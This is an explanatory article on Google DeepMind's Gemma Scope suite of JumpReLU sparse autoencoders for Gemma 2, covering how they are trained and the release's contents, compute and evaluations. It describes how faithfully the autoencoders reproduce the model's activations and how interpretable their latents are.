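# Gemma Scope (2024): Google DeepMind's JumpReLU sparse autoencoders for Gemma 2

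## What is Gemma Scope, and why did Google DeepMind release it?

Gemma Scope is a collection of more than 400 sparse autoencoders, small neural networks that help researchers study what happens inside a language model. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, released it on 31 July 2024 for Gemma 2, a family of language models whose weights anyone can download. Nanda, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) announced it in *Smaller, Safer, More Transparent*, alongside the smallest Gemma 2 model, which has about 2 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts).

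The project belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out how a trained network produces its outputs. Developers choose a model's architecture and training data, but they do not write the procedures it learns and often cannot explain them. In the release announcement, *Gemma Scope* (2024), the Google DeepMind team said it hoped better tools would eventually help the field prevent hallucinations (confident false statements) and guard against deception or manipulation by autonomous AI agents.

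### Activations and mixed neurons

Gemma 2 is a transformer, the standard design for language models. It splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a vector, an ordered list of numbers. According to the Gemma Team's *Gemma 2* (2024), this vector has 2,304 entries in the 2B model, 3,584 in the 9B model and 4,608 in the 27B model. It passes through 26, 42 or 46 layers respectively, and each layer adds another vector to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues call this running sum the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021).

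Each layer has an attention sublayer followed by an MLP (multilayer perceptron) sublayer. In the attention sublayer, several heads work in parallel, each taking information from one token's residual stream and writing it into another's. The MLP sublayer then works on each token separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function and multiplies by another matrix. The numbers in the middle of this calculation are the neurons. An activation is the vector that the model computes at a particular place for one token. Gemma Scope covers three places, or sites, in each layer: the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream after both sublayers.

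Many neurons respond to several unrelated concepts, although early interpretability researchers hoped that each would stand for one. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, Korean text and HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a web server). Other neurons do respond to a single concept, and *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), an earlier paper from the same group at the AI company Anthropic, shows both kinds, often in the same layer. Still, most of the field in 2024 assumed that neurons normally respond to several concepts, a premise that work from 2026 disputes.

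The usual explanation was superposition. A model has more concepts to represent than it has neurons, but any one passage of text involves only a few of them. The network can therefore give each concept its own direction, a pattern across many neurons, with some interference when two concepts occur together. A single neuron then takes part in many directions, so its value alone reveals little about which concepts are present.

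Bricken and colleagues found a further cause of mixed neurons, which applies even without superposition. Imagine a model with a single on/off neuron and four equally likely situations, A to D, each followed by its own token. If the neuron fires only in A, the model predicts A's token perfectly but has to guess among three tokens in the other situations, for an average prediction loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires in both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is only ln 2, or about 0.69, so training favors the mixed neuron. After also failing to train models whose neurons each respond to one thing, the group gave up on that approach and instead decomposed ordinary models after training.

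### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, relies on the fact that few concepts are relevant at once. Google DeepMind's own example is that a model will draw on relativity when someone asks about Einstein and on eggs when the subject is omelettes, but probably not on relativity for omelettes. An SAE learns a large dictionary of directions and tries to rebuild every activation from a handful of them. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, the technical report on the release, define it with two equations. For an activation $\mathbf{x}$ of $n$ numbers,

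$$\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}) = \sigma(\mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}} + \mathbf{W}_{\text{enc}}\,\mathbf{x})$$

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}} + \mathbf{W}_{\text{dec}}\,\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x})$$

The first line is the encoder. It multiplies the activation by a matrix and adds a constant vector, which yields $M$ scores, one for each dictionary entry. The function $\sigma$ then turns most of the scores into zeros; in Gemma Scope it is a JumpReLU, which removes every score below a learned threshold. The second line is the decoder. Each column of $\mathbf{W}_{\text{dec}}$ is one direction $\mathbf{d}_i$, so the reconstruction $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ is a weighted sum of the directions whose scores survived, plus a constant:

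$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}} + \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

Lieberum and colleagues call the dictionary entries latents. They reserve the word "feature" for the concepts that the language model is thought to represent, because the two may not coincide. The SAE's width, $M$, is its number of latents, and it is much larger than $n$. L0 is the average number of latents with a non-zero score on a token. One group of Gemma Scope SAEs on the residual stream of the 9B model has an L0 of about 50. At a width of 131,072, such an SAE reconstructs 3,584 numbers from about 50 directions, using about one latent in 2,600.

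An SAE is trained to reproduce the activation closely and to use few latents, so that a person can read the result. Close reproduction is easier with more latents, so a coefficient in the training objective sets the balance between the two goals. Different settings of the coefficient give SAEs of different sparsity.

Researchers don't specify which concepts the SAE should find, so they have to work out what each latent means afterwards, usually from the passages on which it is most active. Google DeepMind shows one that responds to "hot" in "hot cakes", to "Croesus" in "rich like Croesus" and to "nail" in "hit the nail on the head", and interprets it as a latent for idioms. A different set of examples might undermine that interpretation.

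### The case for a public suite

Lieberum and colleagues considered SAEs promising but immature, and they thought the cost of training them was keeping researchers outside industry from doing ambitious work. SAEs are much larger than older tools. A linear probe, a simple classifier that detects one concept from labelled examples, needs one weight for each number in the activation, or about 3,600 for the 9B model's residual stream. A steering vector, which researchers add to the activations to change the model's behaviour, is the same size. An SAE of width 131,072 at the same site has two matrices of 3,584 by 131,072 entries, or roughly 940 million parameters in total. At a width of about a million, it has 7.5 billion, almost as many as the language model itself.

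Earlier research had also left a gap. Bricken and colleagues applied SAEs to a transformer with a single layer and 512 neurons. Work on modern models mostly dealt with the residual stream at one depth, and some of the largest efforts used proprietary models. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, which Anthropic first put online in 2024, Templeton, Mosconi and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs with up to 34 million latents on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a proprietary model. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained one with 16 million latents on activations from OpenAI's GPT-4. They published code and autoencoders for open models, but nobody outside OpenAI could build on the GPT-4 result itself.

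A researcher can study which concepts are present at one point in a model using a dictionary for a single layer. Circuit analysis needs a dictionary at every step, because it traces how the model computes an answer by following which latents in one layer feed which latents in the next, and through which sublayer. This is the main argument for covering all layers and sublayers, and it explains most of the expense. Lieberum and colleagues thought that such analysis might be necessary to find out what happens when a larger model reasons step by step in text or picks up a task from examples in its prompt.

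Google DeepMind also had its own interest in the release, saying it wanted Gemma 2 to become "the best model family for open mechanistic interpretability research". In *JumpReLU SAEs early access to Gemma 2 SAEs*, a post from 19 July 2024, the team invited researchers to apply for the 9B weights before the public release and asked for feedback.

The technical report lists open problems for outside researchers, many of which concern the reliability of SAEs themselves. Lieberum and colleagues ask whether SAEs find the "true" concepts in a model, how much they miss, and how robust claims about the meaning of a latent are. They also ask whether the pressure for sparsity creates spurious combinations. An SAE might use one latent instead of two by merging independent concepts that often occur together, as researchers had already seen in toy models. At the time there was no agreed measure of a good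 SAE, so these basic questions about the method were still open.

Suggested practical uses include detecting and fixing jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its safety training), finding new ones, and testing steering with SAE latents against ordinary steering vectors. SAEs have to be compared with fair baselines in these tasks because they take more compute to train than simpler methods. If a probe with a few thousand weights detects a jailbreak equally well, the SAE's success doesn't justify training one.

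The proposals on circuits are more exploratory. They include finding the procedure Gemma 2 2B uses to add numbers and extending an existing circuit-finding algorithm for SAEs to larger models. Lieberum and colleagues also wanted to know what changes inside a raw model during fine-tuning, the further training that turns it into a product.

### What the release contains

The table gives the full inventory. "Base" models have had only their initial training on text, while the instruction-tuned (IT) model was also trained to follow instructions in chat. Widths are powers of two, so "16K" stands for 16,384 and "1M" for 1,048,576. Layer numbers start from zero. The last column counts each combination of model, site, layer and width once.

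| Model | Site | Layers | Width | Training tokens per SAE | Count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B base (26 layers) | Attention, MLP, residual | All | 16K; 65K | 4 billion; 8 billion | 156 |
| 2B base | Residual | 12 | 32K, 131K, 262K, 524K | 8 billion | 4 |
| 2B base | Residual | 5, 12, 19 | 1M | 16 billion | 3 |
| 2B base | MLP transcoders | All | 16K | 4 billion | 26 |
| 9B base (42 layers) | Attention, MLP, residual | All | 16K; 131K | 4 billion; 8 billion | 252 |
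| 9B base | Residual | 20 | 32K, 65K, 262K, 524K | 8 billion | 4 |
| 9B base | Residual | 9, 20, 31 | 1M | 16 billion | 3 |
| 27B base (46 layers) | Residual | 10, 22, 34 | 131K | 8 billion | 3 |
| 9B IT (42 layers) | Residual | 9, 20, 31 | 16K; 131K | 4 billion; 8 billion | 6 |

The figure of "more than 400" SAEs comes from the complete sets for the two smaller models. The 2B set has 156 (26 layers × 3 sites × 2 widths) and the 9B set has 252 (42 × 3 × 2), for a total of 408. The release also includes 23 other SAEs and 26 transcoders, which predict an MLP's output from its input. The 408 SAEs hold about 25 million latents, and six of the additional SAEs, each of width 1M, add another 6 million, which brings the total above the 30 million that Google DeepMind advertises. Many of these latents probably duplicate one another across layers and widths.

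Lieberum and colleagues also give a total of over 2,000 SAEs, because they trained most combinations at several sparsity settings. Four or five versions per combination are enough to reach that total. For example, Google's *gemma-scope-2b-pt-res* repository holds six SAEs for layer 12 of the 2B model at width 1M, with average L0 values of 19, 26, 58, 73, 107 and 207. Users therefore have to choose a sparsity as well as a layer and a width, and two studies that both used Gemma Scope may have used quite different SAEs.

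Extra SAE widths at layer 12 of the 2B model and layer 20 of the 9B model complete a series from 16K to 524K in the middle of each network. The series is for studying feature splitting, in which several specialised latents in a wider SAE replace one broad latent in a narrow SAE. The 27B and IT models have SAEs only at roughly a quarter, half and three-quarters of their depth, which is not enough coverage for circuit analysis. The team trained the IT model's SAEs on ordinary pretraining documents wrapped in the chat format rather than on real conversations.

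Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* landing page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, links to nine repositories of weights and to tutorials on loading the SAEs and training new ones. Gemma Scope is licensed under CC-BY-4.0, which allows reuse and modification with attribution. Gemma 2 has its own custom licence, so anyone who runs the two together has to comply with both. According to Google's *Gemma Scope* documentation, the original suite is still available alongside a successor for the newer Gemma 3 models.

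Two other tools came with the weights. Neuronpedia's *Gemma Scope* (2024) is an interactive demo for beginners that requires no programming, on a website that hosts browsable pages for SAE latents. It uses a single SAE, for the residual stream of the 2B model at layer 20, with a width of 16K and an L0 of 71. The team used the other tool, a code library called Mishax, to access Gemma 2's internal activations. According to Ecosyste.ms' *Mishax* entry, researchers can use it to insert probes into someone else's model code and read or replace values while the model runs, without maintaining a separate copy of that code.

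### Data, storage and compute

The training text came from the same distribution as the pretraining data of Gemma 1, the previous generation of models. The team ran Gemma 2 on this text and recorded the activations. They left out those for padding and the markers at the start and end of a text, and shuffled the rest in batches of about a million. They then trained each SAE on 4, 8 or 16 billion tokens, depending on its width.

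The activations take up far more storage than the text. At one site of the 9B model, 8 billion tokens × 3,584 numbers × 4 bytes is about 1.15 × 10¹⁴ bytes, or 104 tebibytes (TiB), which Lieberum and colleagues round to 100. Attention outputs are slightly larger, at 4,096 numbers per token (16 heads × 256). The same calculation for every site and layer of the 2B and 9B models gives about 18 pebibytes (PiB, 1,024 TiB each), close to the 17 in the technical report. The longer runs for the widest SAEs, the 27B activations and a generous reserve brought the total to about 20 PiB, which Google DeepMind likens to a million copies of English Wikipedia.

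Lieberum and colleagues stored the activations on disk because they calculated that keeping them for 10 to 100 days was typically at least ten times cheaper than using the model to regenerate them once. The team needed the activations many times, since they trained SAEs of several widths and sparsities at every site and had to repeat some runs with new settings. They recommend generating activations during training instead if a laboratory has little disk space or slow disks, or already knows the exact settings it wants.

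Disk speed was the next bottleneck. On eight of Google's TPUv3 chips, an SAE of width 131K processed a batch of 4,096 activations in 45 milliseconds. At that rate, processing 8 billion tokens takes about a day, and the disks must supply about 1.2 gibibytes per second throughout. Dozens of jobs reading separately would have overloaded them. The team put shared servers between the disks and the training jobs, so that a single read could feed every SAE at the same site and layer. If one job crashed or fell behind, the servers could loop through the data again to supply the batches it had missed. As a result, different SAEs did not always see the same data in the same order, but the team thought the tradeoff was well worth making.

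Gemma Scope's total computation was over 20% of the training compute of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, according to the technical report, and about 15% of Gemma 2 9B's, according to Google DeepMind's announcement. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) counts six operations per parameter per training token, which gives 3.14 × 10²³ operations for GPT-3, with its 174.6 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens. Gemma 2 9B has 9.24 billion parameters, including the table that turns tokens into vectors, and trained on 8 trillion tokens. The same rule gives 4.4 × 10²³ operations, and 15% of that is 6.7 × 10²², or 21% of GPT-3's total. Without the token table the result is 19%, so the two published figures agree to within rounding.

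Gemma 2 9B was trained partly to imitate the predictions of a larger model, and the 15% figure leaves out the compute used to produce those predictions. Including it would make Gemma Scope's share smaller.

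## How does a JumpReLU sparse autoencoder work?

An SAE's encoder computes a score for each latent, called a pre-activation, and an activation function then sets most of these scores to zero. Early SAEs for language models used a ReLU, which sets negative scores to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Gemma Scope's JumpReLU also sets positive scores to zero if they are below a threshold. The thresholds add only one trainable number per latent, but ordinary training methods cannot adjust them.

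### The trouble with ReLU

The directions in a large dictionary overlap, so a latent often receives a small positive pre-activation when its concept is absent. For example, a latent might have a pre-activation of 0.05 on a token without its concept and 0.8 on a token with it. A ReLU outputs both values unchanged, so the latent counts as active on both tokens. Lowering the encoder's bias by 0.1 removes the false activation but also reduces the true one to 0.7. A JumpReLU with a threshold of 0.3 removes the false activation and leaves the true one at 0.8.

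Lowering the bias by 0.1 removes an eighth of a score of 0.8 but half of a score of 0.2, so the decoder can't fully make up for it by scaling the scores back up.

*Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) gives a noisier example, in which a concept is present half the time. The pre-activation has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 when the concept is absent, and a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5 when it is present. With a plain ReLU, the latent is active in half of the cases where the concept is absent. A threshold of 1 reduces that to 16% and misses only about 2% of the cases where the concept is present. Lowering the bias by 1 would separate the cases equally well, but it would also reduce the latent's typical activation from 2 to 1 when the concept is present.

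The usual training objective makes the underestimation worse. ReLU SAEs are trained with an L1 penalty, a coefficient $\lambda$ times the sum of all the scores, which pushes down large, correct scores along with small, false ones. Suppose a single latent should have the score $a$. The loss for a score $f$ is $(a-f)^2 + \lambda f$, which is lowest at $f = a - \lambda/2$. This is always a little too small, an error researchers call shrinkage.

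*Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum et al., 2024), the paper that introduced JumpReLU SAEs, describes a second weakness of the L1 penalty. Training can shrink the encoder's scores and lengthen the decoder's directions to match, which reduces the penalty without making the SAE any sparser. Developers have to prevent this, usually by fixing the length of every direction.

### The function and its loss

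For a pre-activation $z$ and a threshold $\theta > 0$, the function is

$$\text{JumpReLU}_\theta(z) = z\,H(z-\theta),$$

where $H$ is a step function, equal to 1 for positive inputs and 0 for negative ones. Each latent has its own threshold. The training loss for an activation $\mathbf{x}$ with reconstruction $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ is

$$\mathcal{L}(\mathbf{x}) = \|\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2 + \lambda\,\|\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x})\|_0 .$$

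The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is $\lambda$ times the number of active latents, so a latent with a score of 0.8 adds the same penalty as one with a score of 0.1. In the single-latent case, the best score is now exactly $a$, with no shrinkage, if $a^2$ is larger than $\lambda$, and zero otherwise. *AbsTopK* (2025) connects the two designs to older operations in signal processing: soft thresholding, which subtracts a constant and goes with an L1 penalty, and hard thresholding, which keeps a value or sets it to zero and goes with an L0 penalty. The paper presents this connection as a theoretical explanation for JumpReLU's advantage over ReLU.

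Because each threshold is fixed after training, a complicated token can activate many latents and a simple one only a few. A TopK SAE, the design that Gao and colleagues used at OpenAI, keeps the $K$ highest scores on every token, so the number of active latents doesn't vary.

On the other hand, the developer of a TopK SAE chooses $K$ directly, while the L0 of a JumpReLU SAE depends on $\lambda$ and is known only after training. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) calls this a major drawback, since reaching a particular sparsity takes resource-intensive tuning. Rajamanoharan and colleagues had already tried replacing the penalty with $\lambda\,(\text{L0}/\text{target}-1)^2$, though Gemma Scope kept the original. On the residual stream at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, the replacement penalty produced SAEs close to the target L0 and about as faithful as the ordinary ones.

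### How training moves a threshold

Neural networks learn by gradient descent, which calculates how a tiny change in each parameter would change the loss, then moves the parameter in the direction that reduces the loss. This doesn't work for a threshold, because a tiny change in it almost always leaves the loss unchanged. If a latent's pre-activation on some token is 0.8, moving its threshold from 0.300 to 0.301 has no effect on the output, the error or the count of active latents. The loss for that token jumps when the threshold crosses 0.8 and is otherwise constant.

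The average loss over all tokens is smooth, however. Among billions of tokens, some have a pre-activation between 0.300 and 0.301, and the change switches the latent off for them. Their reconstruction error changes and their sparsity penalty falls by $\lambda$. Rajamanoharan and colleagues derived the slope of this expected loss for latent $i$:

$$\frac{\partial\,\mathbb{E}[\mathcal{L}]}{\partial\theta_i} = \Big(\mathbb{E}\big[J_i(\mathbf{x})\,\big|\,\pi_i(\mathbf{x})=\theta_i\big]-\lambda\Big)\,p_i(\theta_i).$$

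Here $\pi_i(\mathbf{x})$ is the pre-activation, and $p_i(\theta_i)$ is the density of tokens whose pre-activation lies right at the threshold. $J_i$ is the squared error that the latent saves when it is only just active. If $\mathbf{r}$ is what remains of the activation after subtracting the decoder's constant and the contributions of all other latents, and the direction $\mathbf{d}_i$ has length 1, then

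$$J_i = \|\mathbf{r}\|^2 - \|\mathbf{r}-\theta_i\mathbf{d}_i\|^2 = 2\theta_i\,\mathbf{d}_i\!\cdot\!\mathbf{r}-\theta_i^2 .$$

When a barely active latent reduces the error by more than $\lambda$ on average, the slope is positive and gradient descent lowers the threshold, so the latent becomes active more often. When it reduces the error by less than $\lambda$, the threshold rises. The threshold settles where the average reduction equals $\lambda$.

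In the ideal case, the latent explains the whole remaining error, so $\mathbf{r} = \theta_i\mathbf{d}_i$. The saving is then $\theta_i^2$, and the threshold settles at $\sqrt{\lambda}$. For the group of 9B SAEs with an L0 of about 50, $\lambda$ is 0.0006, which gives an ideal threshold of about 0.024. Overlapping latents push real thresholds away from this value. For example, if only three-quarters of a borderline score corresponds to actual error, the saving is half as large and the threshold has to rise to $\sqrt{2\lambda}$, or about 0.035.

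The exact slope depends on all possible activations, but a training step sees only a batch of them. The team estimates it with a straight-through estimator, which keeps the step function when the network runs but uses an artificial slope to calculate gradients. This artificial slope is zero except in a narrow window around the threshold, whose width $\varepsilon$ is called the bandwidth. In Gemma Scope $\varepsilon$ is 0.001, so only tokens with a pre-activation within 0.0005 of the threshold affect the estimate. The program adds up the differences between the error saved and $\lambda$ for these tokens, then divides by the batch size times $\varepsilon$. Rajamanoharan and colleagues show that this is equivalent to kernel density estimation, a standard way to estimate how densely data lie around a point. The "kernel" is the shape of the window. They used a rectangle, and smoother shapes gave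 similar results.

The choice of bandwidth trades bias against noise. According to Lieberum and colleagues, a wide window gives stable but biased estimates, and the resulting SAEs are sparse but less faithful than they could be. If the window is too narrow, the estimates are so noisy that the thresholds fail to train and the SAE never becomes sparse. In a reply under *JumpReLU SAEs early access to Gemma 2 SAEs*, the developers wrote that at a bandwidth of 0.001, hardly any of the 4,096 activations in a batch fall inside the window, even for the most frequent latents. They say training still works because each step moves the threshold only slightly, so the noise averages out over many steps.

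Only the thresholds receive a gradient from the sparsity penalty, so the encoder and decoder weights train purely to reduce reconstruction error, as in a TopK SAE. The developers also tried passing substitute gradients to the other parameters, but this worked worse.

### The Gemma Scope recipe

Activations differ in size by several orders of magnitude between layers and sites, so a value of $\lambda$ that suits one site would be useless at another. Lieberum and colleagues divided the activations at each site by a constant that makes their mean squared length equal to 1, which let them use the same bandwidth and learning rate in every run. This scaling also makes $\lambda$ easier to interpret. At $\lambda = 0.0006$, fifty active latents add as much to the loss as a reconstruction error of 3% of the mean squared length.

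Each run began with all thresholds at 0.001 and no sparsity penalty. The penalty rose to its full value over the first 10,000 steps, or about 41 million activations. After every update, the team rescaled the decoder's directions to length 1. An L0 penalty doesn't strictly require this, and Rajamanoharan and colleagues later got the same balance of sparsity and fidelity without it.

After training, the team multiplied the thresholds and bias vectors by the site's constant so users can feed in Gemma 2's raw activations. If the constant were 100, a threshold of 0.024 during training would appear as 2.4 in the released file. Thresholds in the released files are therefore not directly comparable between sites.

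### Comparison with Gated and TopK SAEs

Two other designs, TopK and the Gated SAE, had already addressed the faults of ReLU. The Gated SAE, from the same Google DeepMind team, calculates separately whether a latent is active and how large its score should be. In the usual version, the two calculations share their weights up to a scaling factor, which makes a Gated SAE mathematically equivalent to a JumpReLU SAE. However, its training still relies on an L1 penalty and needs an extra loss term.

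*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that earlier tests of Gated and TopK SAEs are hard to compare because they differed in how they matched widths, measured fidelity and dealt with unused latents. Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained JumpReLU, Gated and TopK SAEs on the same model, Gemma 2 9B, each with a width of 131K and 8 billion training tokens. They covered layers 9, 20 and 31 and all three sites, at several levels of sparsity. They measured fidelity mainly by delta loss, the rise in the language model's prediction loss when the reconstruction replaces the true activation.

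At equal L0, JumpReLU SAEs were consistently more faithful than Gated SAEs and at least as faithful as TopK SAEs, often slightly more so. They also took less compute to train than either. TopK SAEs need extra compute because they have to partially sort their scores on every token.

JumpReLU SAEs also had few dead latents, which the paper defines as those active on fewer than one token in 10 million. Dead latents waste capacity, and developers often need special measures against them, but JumpReLU SAEs needed none. TopK SAEs also had few, with the help of an extra loss term. The original Gated SAEs had about 40% dead latents at layer 20, even though the team periodically reset the unused ones.

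A later comparison, *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), ranked the designs differently, though its team included two of JumpReLU's developers. It tested seven kinds of SAE trained on the residual stream at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Below an L0 of 100, BatchTopK was the most faithful, followed by TopK, then JumpReLU and Gated, with ReLU last. BatchTopK is a variant of TopK that fixes the average number of active latents over a batch instead of the number on each token. Between 100 and 500, most of the differences nearly disappeared. These SAEs were at most half as wide as those in the Google DeepMind study and were trained on 500 million tokens, a sixteenth as many, which may have affected the order. ReLU's last place agrees with earlier work, but JumpReLU's small lead over TopK in the Google DeepMind study seems to depend on the set-up.

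JumpReLU was still a common choice two years later. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses it as the main method for Qwen3, Alibaba's family of open models, citing Gemma Scope's results.

### Very frequent latents

Some latents in JumpReLU and TopK SAEs are active on more than 10% of tokens, which is odd for a method meant to find rare concepts. These latents tend to be harder to interpret than others, and Gated SAEs have fewer of them. Even in the least sparse SAEs of the 2024 comparison, they made up under 0.06% of latents, or at most 78 of 131,072. That share understates their importance, because 78 latents each active on a tenth of tokens would account for about eight of the active latents on an average token.

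In a 2025 follow-up, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues traced the problem to the L0 penalty, which depends only on how often latents are active on average. One latent active on half of all tokens adds as much to the penalty as 500 latents each active on one token in a thousand. The team added a term that grows with the square of each latent's frequency and trained new SAEs on the instruction-tuned 9B model. Most of the very frequent latents disappeared, and fidelity fell only slightly. The team was unsure whether this was an improvement, since the new penalty might split a frequent, obscure latent into several rarer and equally obscure ones.

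It might also remove something real. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues studied the very frequent latents in Gemma Scope's SAEs for the 2B model in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025). In one experiment, they removed the directions of such latents from the layer 25 activations and trained a new SAE on what was left. The new SAE had almost no very frequent latents. Removing the directions of an equal number of ordinary latents didn't have this effect, so the very frequent latents come largely from Gemma 2's activations and not from the SAE's training.

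Many of these latents come in pairs that point in nearly opposite directions. A latent's score cannot be negative, so an SAE needs two latents to represent a quantity that can be positive or negative. Sun and colleagues explained fewer than half of these latents. They linked some to information that is relevant on nearly every token, such as the position in a sentence, the first letter of the next token or how uncertain the model's prediction is.

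### Can people interpret the latents?

Rajamanoharan and colleagues first used human raters to test whether people could tell what the latents mean, since a faithful reconstruction is of little use if they can't. They chose 81 SAEs spanning three designs, three sites, three layers and three levels of sparsity, with an L0 near 20, 75 or 150. Each of five raters saw one latent from every SAE, in random order and without knowing the design. For each latent, the raters read passages that activated it to different degrees and judged whether it mostly stood for a single concept, answering "yes", "maybe" or "no".

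The 405 ratings were similar for all three designs. With 135 ratings per design, the margin of error for a share near one half is about eight percentage points, so the study could have detected a large difference but not a small one.

The second study was automated and much larger, covering 1,000 latents from each of 154 SAEs. Gemini Flash, one of Google's language models, received passages marked with a latent's activity on a scale from 0 to 10 and wrote an explanation of what the latent responds to. It then used the explanation to predict the latent's activity on each token of the same passages, without access to the true values. The score is the correlation between the predicted and true values. JumpReLU's average score was slightly higher than Gated's, but scores varied far more among latents of the same design than between designs. Lieberum and colleagues conclude that both studies show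 "little discernible difference" between JumpReLU, TopK and Gated SAEs.

As a baseline, the team also scored an SAE with random weights at layer 20. Its scores were much lower, though clearly above zero. Training the SAE therefore makes its latents easier to explain, but this baseline can't show whether the latents reflect anything Gemma 2 learned, because Gemma 2 was fully trained in both cases.

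In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) replaced the weights of Pythia models, a family of open research models, with random numbers. They trained SAEs on the activations of both the random and the trained versions. A language model then wrote explanations of the latents and used them to judge which tokens in a passage had activated each one. In the largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, the scores for these judgments overlapped between the random and trained versions. The scores differed more clearly in the smallest models.

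The latents differed more than the scores did. Latents from random models tended to respond to one or a few specific tokens in every layer, whereas those from trained models responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers. A latent that is active on a single word is easy to explain, so it can score well even in a network that has learned nothing. Heap and colleagues used TopK SAEs and a different scoring method, so their result doesn't directly overturn the Gemini Flash study. But it does mean that a high average score is weak evidence that an SAE has found the concepts a model uses.

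Smith and colleagues point out another weakness of averages. If every latent counts equally, a few dozen very frequent ones hardly affect the score of an SAE with 131,072 latents, although a user sees them all the time. When the team weighted latents by how often they are active, Gated SAEs seemed to score best at low L0. The finding that the SAEs are equally interpretable therefore depends partly on how the latents are weighted.

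### The developers' verdict

Rajamanoharan and colleagues call JumpReLU SAEs "a mild improvement over prevailing SAE training methodologies" because of their fidelity and because they take less compute to train. They acknowledge that the published comparison covers only one language model, although preliminary experiments on Pythia gave very similar results. They also count the latents that activate very often as a defect, and suspect that JumpReLU SAEs might lose their lead over Gated SAEs if these were removed. The later experiment with the squared-frequency term suggests otherwise, since the modified SAEs still compared favourably with Gated and TopK SAEs on fidelity.

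The design has two extra settings, the initial threshold and the bandwidth. Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that the same values for these settings worked well across models once the activations were normalised. But those values don't suit every kind of data. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark built on artificial activations, sets both to 1.0 instead of 0.001 to get good results.

Their most general reservation is that nobody knew how well fidelity or interpretability scores predict an SAE's usefulness for tasks such as circuit analysis or controlling a model. Karvonen and colleagues later found that fidelity at a given sparsity does not reliably predict this usefulness. In their tests, Matryoshka SAEs, which nest smaller dictionaries inside larger ones to learn both broad and specific concepts, were less faithful than JumpReLU SAEs at low L0 but better at separating independent concepts.

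## How faithfully does Gemma Scope reproduce Gemma 2's activations?

An SAE's reconstruction always differs somewhat from the true activation. Lieberum and colleagues measured the error by its effect on Gemma 2's predictions (delta loss) and by its size (fraction of variance unexplained, or FVU). The two measures gave conflicting results in several tests.

### Delta loss and FVU

A language model gives every possible next token a probability. Its loss on a token, measured in nats, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. To calculate delta loss, the team replaces the activations at one site with the SAE's reconstructions, runs the rest of the model, and subtracts Gemma 2's normal loss from the new loss.

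Suppose Gemma 2 normally gives the correct tokens at two positions probabilities of 0.50 and 0.20, and that these become 0.40 and 0.205 with the SAE in place. The loss rises by 0.223 nats at the first position and falls by 0.025 at the second, so the average rise, or delta loss, is about 0.1. Perplexity is $e$ raised to the loss, which equals the number of equally likely tokens that would give the same loss. A delta loss of 0.1 multiplies perplexity by $e^{0.1}$, or about 1.105, so a perplexity of 10 would rise to about 11.

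FVU ignores the predictions and compares the vectors themselves:

$$\text{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|\mathbf{x}-\bar{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2},$$

where $\bar{\mathbf{x}}$ is the mean activation over the dataset. Imagine an activation with a single entry, whose values on four tokens are 2, 4, 6 and 8. Always guessing the mean, 5, gives a total squared error of 9 + 1 + 1 + 9 = 20. An SAE that outputs 2, 5, 6 and 7 has a total squared error of 2, so its FVU is 0.1. A perfect SAE has an FVU of 0, and one with an FVU above 1 does worse than guessing the mean.

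Lieberum and colleagues calculated both measures on 2,048 sequences of 1,024 tokens (about 2.1 million in total), excluding padding and start- and end-of-text markers. The text came from the same distribution as the SAEs' training data unless they say otherwise. Because the error depends on how many latents an SAE uses, they plotted it against L0 for SAEs trained with different sparsity coefficients at each site and width.

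### One released SAE in numbers

Neuronpedia's *gemma-2-2b · 12-gemmascope-res-16k* page lists SAEBench measurements for one SAE, on the residual stream at layer 12 of the 2B model, with a width of 16K and an L0 of about 80. The measurements use text from the Pile, a public collection, so they aren't directly comparable with Google DeepMind's curves. Gemma 2's loss rises from 2.94 to 3.05 nats with the SAE in place, a delta loss of 0.11, and its perplexity rises by about 12%, from 18.9 to 21.1. The predictions get only modestly worse even though the SAE leaves 25% of the variance in the activations unexplained (an FVU of 0.25).

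The same page lists a loss score of 0.99 out of 1 for the SAE. This sounds better than a 12% rise in perplexity because the score compares the SAE with removing the activation. Removing it raises the loss to 12.44, about the same as guessing at random from Gemma 2's vocabulary of roughly 256,000 tokens. Because this baseline is so weak, an SAE that raised the loss by one nat, nearly tripling perplexity, would still score almost 0.9.

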